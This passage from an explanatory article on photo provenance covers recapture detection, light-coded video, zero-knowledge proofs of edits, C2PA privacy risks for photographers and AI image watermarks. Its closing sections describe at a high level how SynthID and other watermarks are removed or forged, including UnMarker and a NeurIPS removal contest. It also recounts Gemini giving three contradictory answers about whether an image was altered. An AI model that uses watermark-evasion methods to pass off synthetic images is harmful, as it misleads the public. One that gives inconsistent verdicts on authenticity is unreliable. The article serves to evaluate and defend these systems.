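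Truepic's descriptions of its "picture of a picture" check don't include the method or the error rate. For VeraSnap, another capture app, Sood and colleagues cite an accuracy above 96% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, an insurer who receives 1,000 honest photographs would have to query about 50 of them. The insurer can ask those customers for another picture, but someone who photographed a shooting can't retake the photograph.

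### How well recapture detection works

Liu and colleagues tested a depth check on two ordinary phones. Their program, also called Scoop, compares two depth maps, because a check for flatness alone would also flag real walls and floors. One map comes from the phone's time-of-flight sensor, which emits light and calculates distances from the light that returns. The other comes from an AI model that estimates depth from the photograph alone. For picture D, the model would infer a street stretching into the distance, while the sensor would measure a flat surface a few metres away. Scoop highlights the mismatch, and the viewer decides what it means.

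The team collected 122 scenes, about two thirds of them recaptures, and recorded each with both phones. The recaptures used three large televisions (LCD, OLED and mini-LED), a projector and several life-size cardboard figures.

| Phone | Recaptures detected | Ordinary scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 94.81% | Probably about 2% |
| iPhone 14 Pro, with a coarser depth map | 90.91% | 17.78% |
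| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.03% | 17.78% |

The paper gives the iPhone's false-alarm rate as 0.02%. This looks like a misprint, because with only about 45 ordinary scenes, a single false alarm would make the rate about 2%.

The quality of the depth sensor matters a lot. The Samsung phone had trouble with a reflective television and with scenes that mixed displays and real objects, where it detected less than half as many recaptures as the iPhone. The iPhone's detailed depth maps also made the analysis slow. It took an average of 69 seconds per photograph on a powerful computer, though the team had not yet tried to speed it up.

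Scoop should cope with unfamiliar screens better than a moiré detector, because it doesn't rely on the pattern of any particular display. The team also tested it on different pictures from those used to develop it. But the test included only two phones and a handful of displays, and the results apply only to flat displays within about eight metres. That range covers a television in a living room, but much of the street in genuine picture A would be too far away for the sensor. Scoop also can't judge a picture of something that was flat to begin with, such as a signed contract.

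Software that needs only the picture could work with far more cameras. Sood and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise photographs of screens, to stop people from forwarding photographs of private pictures, for instance from dating apps. It misclassified about 1–2% of 450 test images and did worse on OLED screens. The training data may have included the same screens and cameras as the test, so the error rate on unfamiliar devices could be much higher. The system shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before analysing it. This would remove much of the screen's fine pattern, so the network presumably relies on coarser clues such as colour and uneven light.

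*Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) is a small benchmark for testing detectors under unfamiliar conditions. It uses receipts, and a detector that works on them may not work on photographs of streets.

Recapture also makes it harder to recognise a picture as AI-generated, because photographing a screen or print destroys some of the fine detail that many detectors rely on. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) provides a test set of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, rephotographed from prints, screens and projections. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) used this set to compare detectors. SAFE and NPR, two specialised detectors, recognised fewer than 1% of the fakes, while the best detector reached an accuracy of about 72%. Picture D could therefore carry a valid camera signature and also be harder than B to identify as synthetic.

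### Marking the light instead of the file

*Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a project led by researchers at Cornell University, uses the lights in a room to put a hidden mark into every video recorded there. This suits a press conference, where the organisers can control the lights but not which cameras people bring.

Each lamp brightens and dims slightly in a random-looking pattern, called a code, that only the organisers know. The code's frequencies lie between two and nine cycles per second, and its fluctuations resemble the noise found in any video. An analyst who has the code can measure how closely each pixel's brightness follows it over time. Only surfaces that the lamp lit will follow the code. Together, the measurements form a "code image", which approximates how the scene would look if that lamp were the only light.

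An object added to the video later usually appears black in the code image, because the lamp never shone on it. The code also shows when each part of the video was recorded. In one test, the researchers edited an interview so that the interviewee seemed to support using fake videos in political campaigns. The code showed that the answers had been recorded before the questions, during a sound check.

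The team tried the method in nine real scenes, including a lecture hall, a television interview and an outdoor setting. At a public event, an audience of more than 100 people noticed nothing unusual about the lighting. The equipment was cheap. One lamp cost less than $50, though its dimming circuit needed modification.

The method is mainly for video because the code unfolds over time. A photograph with an exposure of a hundredth of a second captures only one brightness level, and an analyst can't tell whether the code or something else made it slightly brighter. Michael and colleagues describe an earlier approach for still pictures, which places glass balls in the scene and compares the views through them with the rest of the image. The balls must be visible and take up a good part of the frame, so few press photographers would want to use them.

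In the outdoor test, sunlight overwhelmed the code in much of the picture, so the researchers had to use shaded areas to match the video to the code. Fast movement, dark or overexposed surfaces and very heavy compression also weaken the evidence. The team found one limited type of edit that is especially hard to detect, and expects that informed forgers may find others.

Michael and colleagues leave open how to manage access to the codes, which matters because the people who control the lights may also be the people on film. A politician's staff could use the code to expose a doctored clip but refuse to check an embarrassing clip that was genuine. It would be better if someone independent kept the codes.

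### Staged scenes

Someone could block a drain on Mill Street, open a fire hydrant, photograph the water and publish the picture with the caption "River bursts its banks". The picture would pass every depth check because the street and the water are real. Its time and location would also be correct, and the file would be unedited. An insurer has the same problem when a customer dents a car door on purpose and then photographs it.

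No camera check can detect this, because the deception is in how the scene came about. Sony warns that its service doesn't verify what a photo is claimed to show, and the same limit applies to the other systems. To find out about F, an investigator has to ask the neighbours whether the river rose, compare the picture with river-level records, and look for photographs taken from other angles or half an hour earlier, which might show the hydrant.

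Corroborating pictures are much stronger evidence if they come from people who don't know each other. A group of friends could photograph the same staged flood from ten angles, and anyone with an image generator could produce ten views of a flood that never happened. Camera signatures help because faking ten signed pictures takes much more work than generating ten unsigned ones. Reliable capture times also let an investigator put the pictures in order and ask witnesses what was happening at the scene just before the first one was taken.

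## Editing a signed photograph and protecting the photographer

A newspaper that receives ten signed photographs of the flood on Mill Street will edit almost all of them before publishing. It will crop them, shrink them for its website and perhaps blur a child's face, and after any of these changes the camera's signature no longer matches the file. The signatures may also help the police, or a landlord with something to hide, find out whose phones were on the street that morning.

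Newsrooms have written down which edits they consider harmless. *VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh) cites a list of acceptable edits from the Associated Press, and *PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) mentions that the New York Times permits rectangular cropping. It is harder to convince a reader who has only the finished picture that nobody made other edits.

### Three ways to vouch for an edit

Under C2PA, the editing program signs a new manifest and links it to the camera's. Datta and colleagues object that the reader must then trust the program and the security of its signing key as well as the camera. Open-source programs typically cannot protect such a key. The chain of manifests can also reveal what an editor cropped out to protect someone, because the camera's manifest may still contain a thumbnail of the whole picture.

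The newspaper could instead publish the signed original beside the edited version. Naveh and Tromer say this would be enough if the size of the evidence didn't matter. Publishing both works for a colour correction, but it defeats the purpose of blurring a face. An agency can show the original only to a court or an outside expert. That makes sense in a dispute, though everyone else has to trust the court or expert.

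In the third option, the editor publishes only the finished picture, with a mathematical proof that it was made from a camera-signed original using only permitted edits. Datta and colleagues call this "glass-to-glass security", because the reader doesn't have to trust the editing software, the publisher or a fact-checker.

### Proving a crop without showing the rest

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a checker that they know a secret with a certain property, without revealing anything else about it. Here the secret is the original photograph.

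Suppose picture A measures 6,000 by 5,000 pixels, or 30 megapixels, and a woman in a doorway on the left has asked to stay out of the newspaper. The editor cuts off the leftmost 1,500 columns and publishes the rest. Three things are public: the cropped picture *x*, the edit *f* ("remove the leftmost 1,500 columns") and the camera's public key *vk*. The original *w* and the camera's signature *σ* stay secret. In the notation of Datta and colleagues, the editor proves knowledge of a *w* and a *σ* for which

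*f*(*w*) = *x* and SigVerify(*vk*, *w*, *σ*) = 1.

The first equation means that cropping the hidden original gives exactly the published picture. The second means that the camera's signature on that same original is valid. Suppose the editor had also used AI to remove a man from the middle of the street. Cropping the signed original would leave the man in the picture, so the first equation would fail. If the editor instead used the altered version as *w*, the first equation would hold, but the second would fail because no camera signed that version.

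A reader's browser can check this without seeing *w*. The editor's software breaks the crop and the signature check into additions and multiplications and encodes all the numbers as a polynomial. It then publishes a commitment to the polynomial, which hides the numbers and prevents the editor from changing them afterwards. The browser checks the polynomial at random points. If any step of the calculation is wrong, a polynomial that should be zero everywhere is not, and a non-zero polynomial of degree *d* equals zero at no more than *d* points. The chance of missing the error at one random point is therefore at most *d* divided by the number of possible points. With a degree of one billion and 2<sup>128</sup> possible points, that is about 3 in 10<sup>30</sup>. In practice the software derives the "random" points from a hash of the earlier part of the proof, so the editor and the reader don't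 have to exchange messages.

The proof doesn't show that the crop was fair. If someone staged the flood by opening a fire hydrant and then cropped the hydrant out, the proof would still pass, and the hydrant would stay as hidden as the woman. Because the proof relies on the camera's signature, it also can't detect that the photograph was taken of a screen or that the phone was compromised.

The reader should at least know which edit the proof covers. VerITAS makes the edit public. PhotoProof can hide even the choice of edit, which protects privacy better but seems less suitable for news.

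### From small test images to whole photographs

PhotoProof showed in 2016 that such proofs were possible. Each editor in a chain can build on the previous editor's proof without the camera's original, and the final proof covers the whole history. But the prototype handled only small images, and Naveh and Tromer admitted that making proofs was too slow for common picture sizes.

| System | Image in the reported test | Time to make a proof | Main remaining obstacle |
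|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoProof (2016) | Small images | Too long for common sizes | Speed |
| ZK-IMG (2022) | Up to 0.9 megapixels | 7.8 seconds for a crop | Image size |
| VerITAS (2025) | 30 megapixels | Under an hour for a camera's picture | Memory, and a new hash in the camera |
| VIMz (2025) | 33 megapixels | Up to 13–25% faster than its competitors | A flaw that allowed forged proofs |
| HyperVerITAS (2026) | 33 megapixels | 6.6 minutes for a crop | Also needs a new hash in the camera |
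| SPEG (2026) | 2 megapixels | 47 seconds, or 2 in its fast mode | Smaller images |

Checking a proof has been quick from the start. It took milliseconds in PhotoProof and 6.1 milliseconds for the crop in *ZK-IMG* (2022), which found that redoing an edit could take longer than checking its proof. VerITAS takes about two seconds in a browser, and *VIMz* takes less than one second.

Making the proof is slow mainly because of the hash. A camera signs a hash of the picture, so the proof must show that 90 megabytes of hidden data produce that hash. SHA-256 mixes bits in ways that take very many additions and multiplications to express. Even with Poseidon, a hash designed for such proofs, the VerITAS team's machine could not handle one megapixel. VerITAS therefore has the camera first reduce the picture to 4 kilobytes with a different kind of hash, built almost entirely from sums and products.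 The camera then applies Poseidon to those 4 kilobytes and signs the result as usual.

With this method, a proof for a 30-megapixel photograph took up to an hour and cost about $2.42 in rented computing. A signer with more computing power, such as an AI company labelling its own pictures, can do more of the work when it signs, and the proof then takes under five minutes and costs about nine cents.

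Memory was as big a problem as time. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) reports that VerITAS used 75 to 120 gigabytes for one photograph, and that its public code could prove the hash and the crop for only one of the three colour channels. When Greiner and his colleagues extended the code to all three, it ran out of memory at 8 megapixels on a server with 128 gigabytes. Their own system, which encodes the picture differently, proved a crop of a 33-megapixel photograph on a laptop using 27 gigabytes, though VIMz had already handled 33 megapixels with only 10. HyperVerITAS can also prove a crop and a conversion to grey as a single edit, where VerITAS would need a separate proof for each.

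Both VerITAS and VIMz have had security problems, even though proofs of this kind are supposed to remove the need for trust. Converting a colour pixel to grey means taking a weighted average of its red, green and blue values and rounding it. VerITAS reveals the rounding error for every pixel, and Greiner and colleagues warn that someone could combine these errors with the grey picture to reconstruct the original colours quite accurately. HyperVerITAS hides the errors and proves only that they are small. *Verifiable Compression of Images* (Zhang, Zhou and Bünz, 2026) identifies a gap in VIMz that let a forger make valid proofs for unauthorised images, and supplies a fix. A newspaper that used these systems would need independent experts to examine the code, just as it would with a validator.

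For a newspaper's website, the most serious gap was JPEG compression, which earlier systems could not prove. A proof for a cropped picture is of little use once the website saves the picture as a JPEG, because compression changes it again. Sending readers the uncompressed version too would defeat the purpose of compressing it. Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SPEG, which proves the compression of a 1080p image in 47 seconds, on hardware where VerITAS took 227 seconds to prove a simple resize. SPEG's two-second mode again requires the camera to sign something other than a conventional hash. *ZK-JPEG* (Dittmer, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines compression with other edits, such as blurring, so that proving those edits takes little extra computation.

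A newsroom that only needs to crop can use a redactable signature scheme, which is simpler. The camera can hash the picture in blocks and sign the list of hashes. Anyone can then remove blocks and leave their hashes in place, and the signature still covers the blocks that remain. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) proposes croppable signatures for JPEGs and reports that its method is faster and more compact than ZK-IMG. But Datta and colleagues point out that redactable signatures can't cover blurring or ordinary resizing, because those edits change pixel values instead of just deleting them.

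Six minutes on a good laptop is acceptable for an important picture, but probably not for the hundreds a picture desk handles in a day. The bigger obstacle is that cameras would have to produce the new kind of hash. Greiner and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect manufacturers to add it, but several have not yet put their cameras through C2PA's existing conformance program. For now, a newspaper's best option is to let its editing software sign the changes and to keep the original in case of a dispute.

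### How a signed picture can identify its author

If the signed record names the photographer, it still identifies them after part of the picture is hidden. SMPTE's *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025), a conference talk on news workflows, warns that field journalists may face physical danger if their identity, location or equipment becomes known.

Sometimes the name comes from a software account. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in 2026, describes seven scenarios in which someone uses provenance records against the people who made them. In one, which Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells, a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously to investigative reporters. But the filmmaker gave a name, an e-mail address and a country when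 setting up the software. If the program copies those details into the record, the footage is no longer anonymous.

A device's serial number can identify its owner even without an account. In *C2PA Investigations*, Bray (2025) showed that after some routine adjustments to a photograph, Adobe's Lightroom attached records containing the camera body's serial number and the settings of individual edits. The photograph apparently dated from December 2017, years before C2PA existed, so a camera's serial number can end up in a signed record even if the camera never signed anything. Anyone with access to a shop's sales records or a warranty registration could connect that number with a person.

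A certificate reused across pictures works much like a serial number, so one holiday picture posted under a real name can identify the photographer behind anonymous protest pictures. Even without a shared certificate, times, places, lenses and editing habits can link files to one another. WITNESS therefore lists behavioural profiling among the risks.

C2PA creates large amounts of shareable data about creators and can connect to commercial, government and even biometric identity systems, according to a World Privacy Forum review by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon, as summarised in Fortune's *Big Tech’s C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025). The data can also outlast an attempt to remove them. A soft binding is a watermark or visual fingerprint that software uses to find a file's lost manifest. C2PA acknowledges in its *Due Diligence Actions* that this may lead to an earlier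 manifest that still contains information the photographer has since removed. If the photographer of picture A deletes the location before posting it, a reader might still find the location this way.

C2PA has acknowledged these dangers in writing. It says its first harms modelling considered citizen journalists and human rights defenders. Its *Initial Adoption Assessment* describes authorities using provenance data to extend surveillance and to infer criminal intent from a person's past records, and gives that harm four ratings of "high" and one of "moderate".

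C2PA protects photographers mainly by making identity optional. Under its guiding principles, quoted in WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, the specifications must not require anyone's identity and must let creators remove sensitive information, as long as later users can see that something is missing. Version 1.3 of C2PA's specification also allows a signer's identity to be pseudonymous or "completely anonymous".

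These principles bind the people who write the specification. A software company can still require an account, and an editor can still prefer pictures with a name attached. A photographer whose rivals all identify themselves may be unable to stay anonymous in practice.

A photographer can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove something about a statement without revealing the statement itself. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) replaces a location in a C2PA manifest with a proof that it lies near a public reference point. The photographer of picture A could show that the camera recorded a position close to the Mill Street bridge without revealing which window they took it from. The method works with C2PA's existing rules for removing assertions. The proof covers only what the camera recorded, so a false GPS position would give an equally valid proof.

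### Credentials that don't name their holder

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026) gives the example of a photographer who documents human rights abuses and fears reprisals from a hostile government. The photographer wants to stay anonymous but also wants readers to know that the pictures come from someone at Reuters or another agency. The post covers several levels of protection, from pseudonyms to full anonymity, which differ in who can still link the photographer's pictures and in how much damage a revocation does.

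| What signs the picture | Who can link two pictures from one camera | What a revocation removes |
|---|---|---|
| One certificate under a pseudonym | Everyone | All of that camera's pictures |
| One key that a company or agency uses for everyone | Only the company or agency, if it keeps records | Everybody's pictures, unless it can withdraw single ones |
| A new certificate for each picture | Only the issuer, if it keeps records | One picture |
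| An anonymous credential | Nobody | Depends on the design |

Apple's common signature belongs in the second row and Google's Pixel certificates in the third. Unlike an anonymous credential, both depend on a company that could keep records, or that a government could order to keep them.

*Anonymous credentials* (2026), an illustrated introduction, separates issuing a credential from showing it. The agency knows who the photographer is when it issues the credential. When the camera later signs a picture, it attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential from the agency, without revealing which one, and ties the proof to the picture's hash. Even the agency can't tell from two such proofs that they came from the same camera.

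This protection depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have made the proof. If an agency has issued credentials to 2,000 photographers, a hostile government learns only that one of them took the picture. If the government knows that just three of them were in the country that week, the proof still hides which one took the picture, but the photographer is in serious danger. A serial number left in the metadata would remove the protection entirely.

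### Revoking a phone that nobody can identify

Anonymity also protects forgers. *Anonymous C2PA* (Merrill and Scheffler, November 2026) examines this conflict. Suppose someone takes over a phone, as Buchanan did, and uses its anonymous credential to sign picture B, the generated image of a flood. Investigators prove that B is false and want to reject everything else from that phone, but they don't know which phone it was or which other pictures it signed.

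The issuer can limit the damage by making credentials expire after, say, a week. Each phone then has to pass a new security check to get another credential. A phone that fails the check can't renew, but Buchanan's compromised Pixel passed Google's check.

Cryptographers can also block a device without identifying it. The issuer puts picture B on a public list, and every camera must then include with each signature a proof that it did not sign any picture on the list. Honest cameras can make that proof but the forger's phone can't, and nobody learns who owns any of them. The work can grow with the length of the list, and the camera needs a recent copy of it.

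This works well for logging in to a website, where the check happens immediately. Photographs are harder because people check them years later. If the forger signed 50 pictures in March and investigators exposed B in June, the other 49 contain no proof about B, because B was not on the list when the phone signed them. The phone can't sign any more pictures, but the signatures on the old forgeries stay valid.

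To reject those as well, somebody must be able to link them to B afterwards. One way is for each signature to contain a code that looks random but depends on a secret in the phone. An independent authority could keep a copy of the secret and release it after a proven forgery, which would let validators recognise all 50 pictures without learning the owner's name. But the authority could also release the secret from the phone of the photographer documenting abuses. That would link the photographer's pictures to one another and, if any one of them revealed who took it, to a name. Splitting the secret among several organisations in different countries would make such abuse harder, but it would also slow the response to a real forger.

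A photographer in danger can't wait for cameras to offer this. Sending the file privately to a newsroom is probably safer. The newsroom can check the file, then publish a copy without the camera's record, signed by the newsroom instead. Readers then lose the camera's evidence and must trust the newsroom's checks, as they had to with the BBC's clip from Haiti. The newsroom must also keep the photographer's name secret.

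## Watermarks hidden in the image

A watermark consists of faint changes to an image's pixels, so it often survives when people copy the file, convert it to another format or take a screenshot. That makes it harder to lose than a manifest, which people can delete without changing any pixels. A newsroom can delete a camera's manifest to protect the photographer, and someone else can delete one just as easily to hide that a picture came from an AI generator.

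### Marks on generated pictures and marks on photographs

Photographers and agencies, like AI companies, can use watermarks. After capture, they can mark a photograph with a number that identifies the owner or points to a record, such as a manifest that is missing from the file.

If software finds an AI company's mark in a picture of the flood on Mill Street, the picture is probably generated, like B, or edited with AI, like C. An owner's mark only identifies where to look up the picture's history. The mark doesn't show that a camera took the picture, since the owner could have marked B in the same way.

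A picture without an AI watermark may still be AI-generated, because many generators don't add one. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, warns that malicious pictures from open-source models won't carry marks. Even if a generator did mark a picture, the reader's software may not recognise that company's mark, or somebody may have removed it.

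Suppose half of the doubtful pictures that reach a newspaper are generated, and 40% of those carry a mark that the newspaper's software recognises. Out of 1,000 pictures, the software flags 200. Of the other 800, 300 are generated, so finding no mark only lowers the chance that a picture is generated from 50% to 37.5%. Even that small drop assumes that forgers pick their generators at random. If a forger knows about watermarks and uses a generator that doesn't add them, a missing mark is no evidence that the picture is real.

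### Hiding a message in the pixels

The easiest technique to understand is spread spectrum, which *SpreadMark* (2026) combines with a neural network. Each bit of the message has its own secret pattern, which assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, seemingly at random. The encoder adds a faint copy of the pattern to the picture to write a 1 and subtracts it to write a 0. To read the bit, the decoder takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, multiplies it by the pattern's value at that pixel and adds up the results. It reads a positive total as 1 and a negative total as 0.

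This works because the picture is unrelated to the pattern, so the picture's contributions to the total mostly cancel out. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has about 262,000 pixels, and their brightness might typically vary by 50 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. If the encoder changes each pixel by half a step on average, the pattern adds about 131,000 to the total. The picture adds a random amount of around 50 × √262,144, or 25,600, so the pattern's contribution is about five times as large. Thirty-two such patterns together change a typical pixel by less than three steps.

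The patterns have to stay secret, because anyone who had them could remove the mark or add it to other pictures. *SpreadMark* assumes that they stay secret and that the owner never replaces them.

Many newer watermarks leave the choice of pattern to machine learning. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google trains two neural networks together. The encoder *f* hides a message *c* in a picture *x*, and the decoder *g* tries to read it. Between the two steps, the training software applies a random change *τ*, such as compression or a rotation. Training looks for an *f* and a *g* for which

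*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*, *c*))) = *c*

as often as possible, while the visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*, *c*) stays below a fixed limit. Raising the limit makes the mark sturdier but easier to see, and a longer message is harder to hide.

### Where to set the threshold

A decoder returns a string of bits for every picture, including unmarked ones. In the simplest scheme, the software compares these bits with the expected message and reports a watermark if enough of them match.

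Suppose the message has 32 bits, and each bit read from an unmarked picture has an even chance of matching. There are then 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.29 billion, equally likely results. If at least 28 bits must match, up to four can be wrong, and the number of results that pass is

1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449,

where the terms count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four bits wrong. An unmarked picture therefore passes about 9.7 times in a million. That sounds negligible, but a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would get some 9,700 false alarms.

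Requiring all 32 bits to match would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the software would then miss most marks damaged by compression or cropping. Suppose each bit of a damaged mark has an 85% chance of being right.

| Bits that must match | Damaged marks recognised | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 32 | 12% | About 120 |
| 28 of 32 | 46% | About 9,700 |
| 26 of 32 | 81% | About 270,000 |
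| 24 of 32 | 96% | About 3.5 million |

Lowering the threshold from 28 to 26 matching bits out of 32 makes many more damaged watermarks detectable but makes false alarms about 28 times as common. A longer message reduces this problem. Requiring 192 of 256 bits to match allows a quarter of them to be wrong, as does requiring 24 of 32, but an unmarked picture would pass the 256-bit test less than once in a million billion times.

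These figures assume the bits behave like fair coin flips, and Gowal and colleagues point out that with real decoders they usually don't. They prefer to run the decoder on many unmarked pictures and see how high the scores get. If *k* out of *n* unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new picture, the software computes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) and reports a watermark only if the result is below the chosen false-alarm rate. The result can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so promising no more than one false alarm in a million takes about a million unmarked pictures. The software can also compare the new picture with marked pictures in the same way and decline to answer when the result is unclear.

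### Google's SynthID

Google announced SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated images, in August 2023. By October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, and Gowal and colleagues say that all of Google's AI-generated imagery now carries the watermark. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images, alongside C2PA metadata, in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Meta also uses watermarks and has published a set of them called Meta Seal.

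Google adds its SynthID watermark after a model has finished a picture. Some other watermarks are added during generation and need not reduce quality, but each is tied to a particular model, so a checker may need a different detector for every model and version. One SynthID decoder can work for all of them, and the hidden message can distinguish between the models, but the encoder has to alter a finished picture. Google's developers tested whether they could see the alteration by comparing marked and unmarked versions side by side. They aimed for accuracy no better than about 40–60%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

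The published tests cover SynthID-O, a version for other companies that hides 136 bits in an image. Google's researchers marked 10,000 photographs and altered them in 30 ways, including compression, rotation and colour filters. With a threshold allowing 0.1% false alarms, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marked pictures after changes of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe ones. Meta's WAM, the next best, detected 90.62% and 83.37%.

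Google ran this test itself, with changes it had chosen while developing SynthID. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean a million false alarms in a billion unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to check most content that people share on the web. That would need a much stricter threshold, at which decoders would recognise fewer marks.

In 2026, people took screenshots of a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell and shared it across several platforms, but software could still read its SynthID watermark. The Next Web wrote that the watermark "worked exactly as designed", which seems fair, because SynthID is good at confirming that an image carries its watermark.

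The same system can still confuse people who use it. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot Gemini three times about a picture of Levy Armstrong crying that the White House had posted on X. The White House did not dispute that someone had doctored it. Gemini first answered that Google's AI tools had altered the picture, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI had not made it. A decoder should give the same file the same score every time, so the fault may lie with the chatbot rather than the watermark, but someone who asks only once has no way of knowing that.

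### TrustMark, a watermark for photographs

*TrustMark* (2023) describes a watermark that works on images of any size and doesn't depend on an AI generator, so an agency can add it to photographs. Adobe publishes the code. The mark holds 100 bits, enough for about 10<sup>30</sup> different numbers, so every photograph can have its own.

The paper measures damage to the picture by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log<sub>10</sub>(255² / *m*) decibels, where *m* is the average squared change to a pixel. TrustMark scores above 40 decibels, or a typical change of about two and a half steps out of 255. Very cluttered pictures lose the most quality, and the decoder reads their marks least reliably. An agency can use some of the 100 bits to correct a few wrong ones, but this leaves fewer for the number itself.

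In Google's test, the most robust version of TrustMark, which had no error correction, recognised about 79% of marks after random changes but only about 41% after spatial changes such as rotations. The second figure matters to an agency that expects customers to straighten and crop its photographs.

The TrustMark paper also presents a program that removes the mark and restores the picture to within about one step of the original. An owner can use it to replace an old mark, but a thief could use it too.

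### Surviving change and resisting forgery

A watermark is robust if it survives changes to the picture, and resistant to forgery if nobody can transfer it to a picture it doesn't belong to. B goes unnoticed as a fake if its mark doesn't survive. If someone can copy that mark onto A, software will report a genuine photograph of the flood as synthetic, and an official could use that result to deny that Mill Street flooded.

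A watermark can be very robust and still easy to forge. If a mark is the same on every picture, it might survive almost any change, but someone could also copy it onto any other picture. Gowal and colleagues therefore train SynthID to make each mark depend on the picture's content. They also suggest that Google keep a fingerprint of each picture it generates, a short numerical summary that stays similar after small edits. Software would then accept a mark only if the picture also matched a stored fingerprint, so a mark forged on a picture Google didn't generate would fail the check. But storing the fingerprints is expensive, and false matches become more common as the collection grows, so Google might have to delete old fingerprints.

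Young and colleagues consider it difficult but possible to move a watermark from one picture to another, especially with machine learning. In April 2026 a developer known online as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and said he or she could remove its marks and insert them into other pictures. Google firmly denies this, according to AIChief's *Google's AI Watermark System Cracked?*, which summarises a report from The Verge.

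Someone can discredit a real photograph without forging anything. If they have an AI tool make a trivial change to the photograph, the tool may add a genuine AI watermark, and viewers may then assume that the whole scene is invented. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack, because a correct signal leads viewers to the wrong conclusion.

### The case that no watermark can resist removal

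Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. An attacker with limited computing power can't remove a strong watermark without making the output noticeably worse. A weak one withstands only a specified set of changes, such as the 30 in Google's test. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge how good an output is as a response to the original request.
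- The attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality and that, with enough repetition, can lead to practically any other good output.

A generator could return many convincing pictures for the request "a flooded street". Only a small share of them can count as watermarked, or the decoder would also flag many pictures that nobody had marked. If an attacker keeps altering a watermarked picture at random for long enough, while keeping it convincing, it will therefore almost certainly end up unmarked. This holds for every kind of watermark, even if the company keeps its key secret.

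The final picture only has to be as good as the first and can differ from it. That is enough for a forger who wants a believable picture of a flood. It is much less of a threat to an owner's mark on photograph A, because a thief wants that particular photograph.

Zhang and colleagues argue that both assumptions usually hold in practice and will become easier to meet as models improve. A model that can produce good pictures should also be able to judge their quality, and the attacker's tools can be much weaker than the generator. In experiments, they removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks with minor loss of quality.

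The second assumption is easier to question. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) lists the formal conditions, including that the attacker must be able to get from any good output to any other good output without passing through a bad one. It also calculates that aiming for median quality roughly halves the attacker's best possible chance of success. The route from one convincing picture of a flood to a completely different one, through only convincing pictures, could be very long. The proof rules out a permanent watermark under its assumptions, but it doesn't show how much effort a forger needs to remove a particular one.

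### What removal costs in practice

The best-known experiment in removing watermarks is UnMarker, which Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented in 2025. They argue that a mark that is both invisible and robust can be in only a few places in an image, so an attacker doesn't need to know which watermark a company uses. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* states that the method worked more than half the time, including on SynthID. The United Nations University reports that after UnMarker was applied, the most resistant watermark was still detectable in 43% of pictures, and that detection of SynthID fell from 100% to about 21%.

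If a detector flags 43% of marked pictures but only 0.1% of unmarked ones, a flag is strong evidence that a picture is marked. UNU is therefore mistaken in saying that a detection rate below 50% is no better than chance and so essentially worthless. Once forgers use such methods, however, the absence of a flag means very little.

*DeMark* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that removing a watermark with UnMarker noticeably reduces image quality and takes up to five minutes per picture. At that speed, a million pictures would take one processor nine and a half years. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that their main goal is to make attacks infeasible at scale. By that standard, SynthID may still be useful against mass-produced forgeries, but a five-minute wait is unlikely to stop someone who needs only one picture of a flood.

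A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, tested removal more widely. Teams knew which type of watermark they faced in only one of the contest's two parts. Ding, An and colleagues, in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, report 2,722 entries from 298 teams. On average, the five best teams removed the marks from at least 89% of the pictures while keeping the quality high.

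*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which removed 95.7% of the unknown marks and 96.3% of the known ones. Keeping the type of watermark secret therefore gave almost no protection. The team calls the effect on quality negligible, and the differences are hard to see in its examples. For one watermark, though, its pictures scored 28 decibels on the measure that TrustMark uses, which corresponds to a typical change of about ten steps per pixel. That is about four times as large as the changes TrustMark makes to add a mark.

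Forgers may not need specialised software either. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested ordinary image models against a research watermark. One commercial model left 56% of the marks detectable, compared with 18% for the best version of UnMarker. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (November 2026) proposes a watermark designed to withstand UnMarker.

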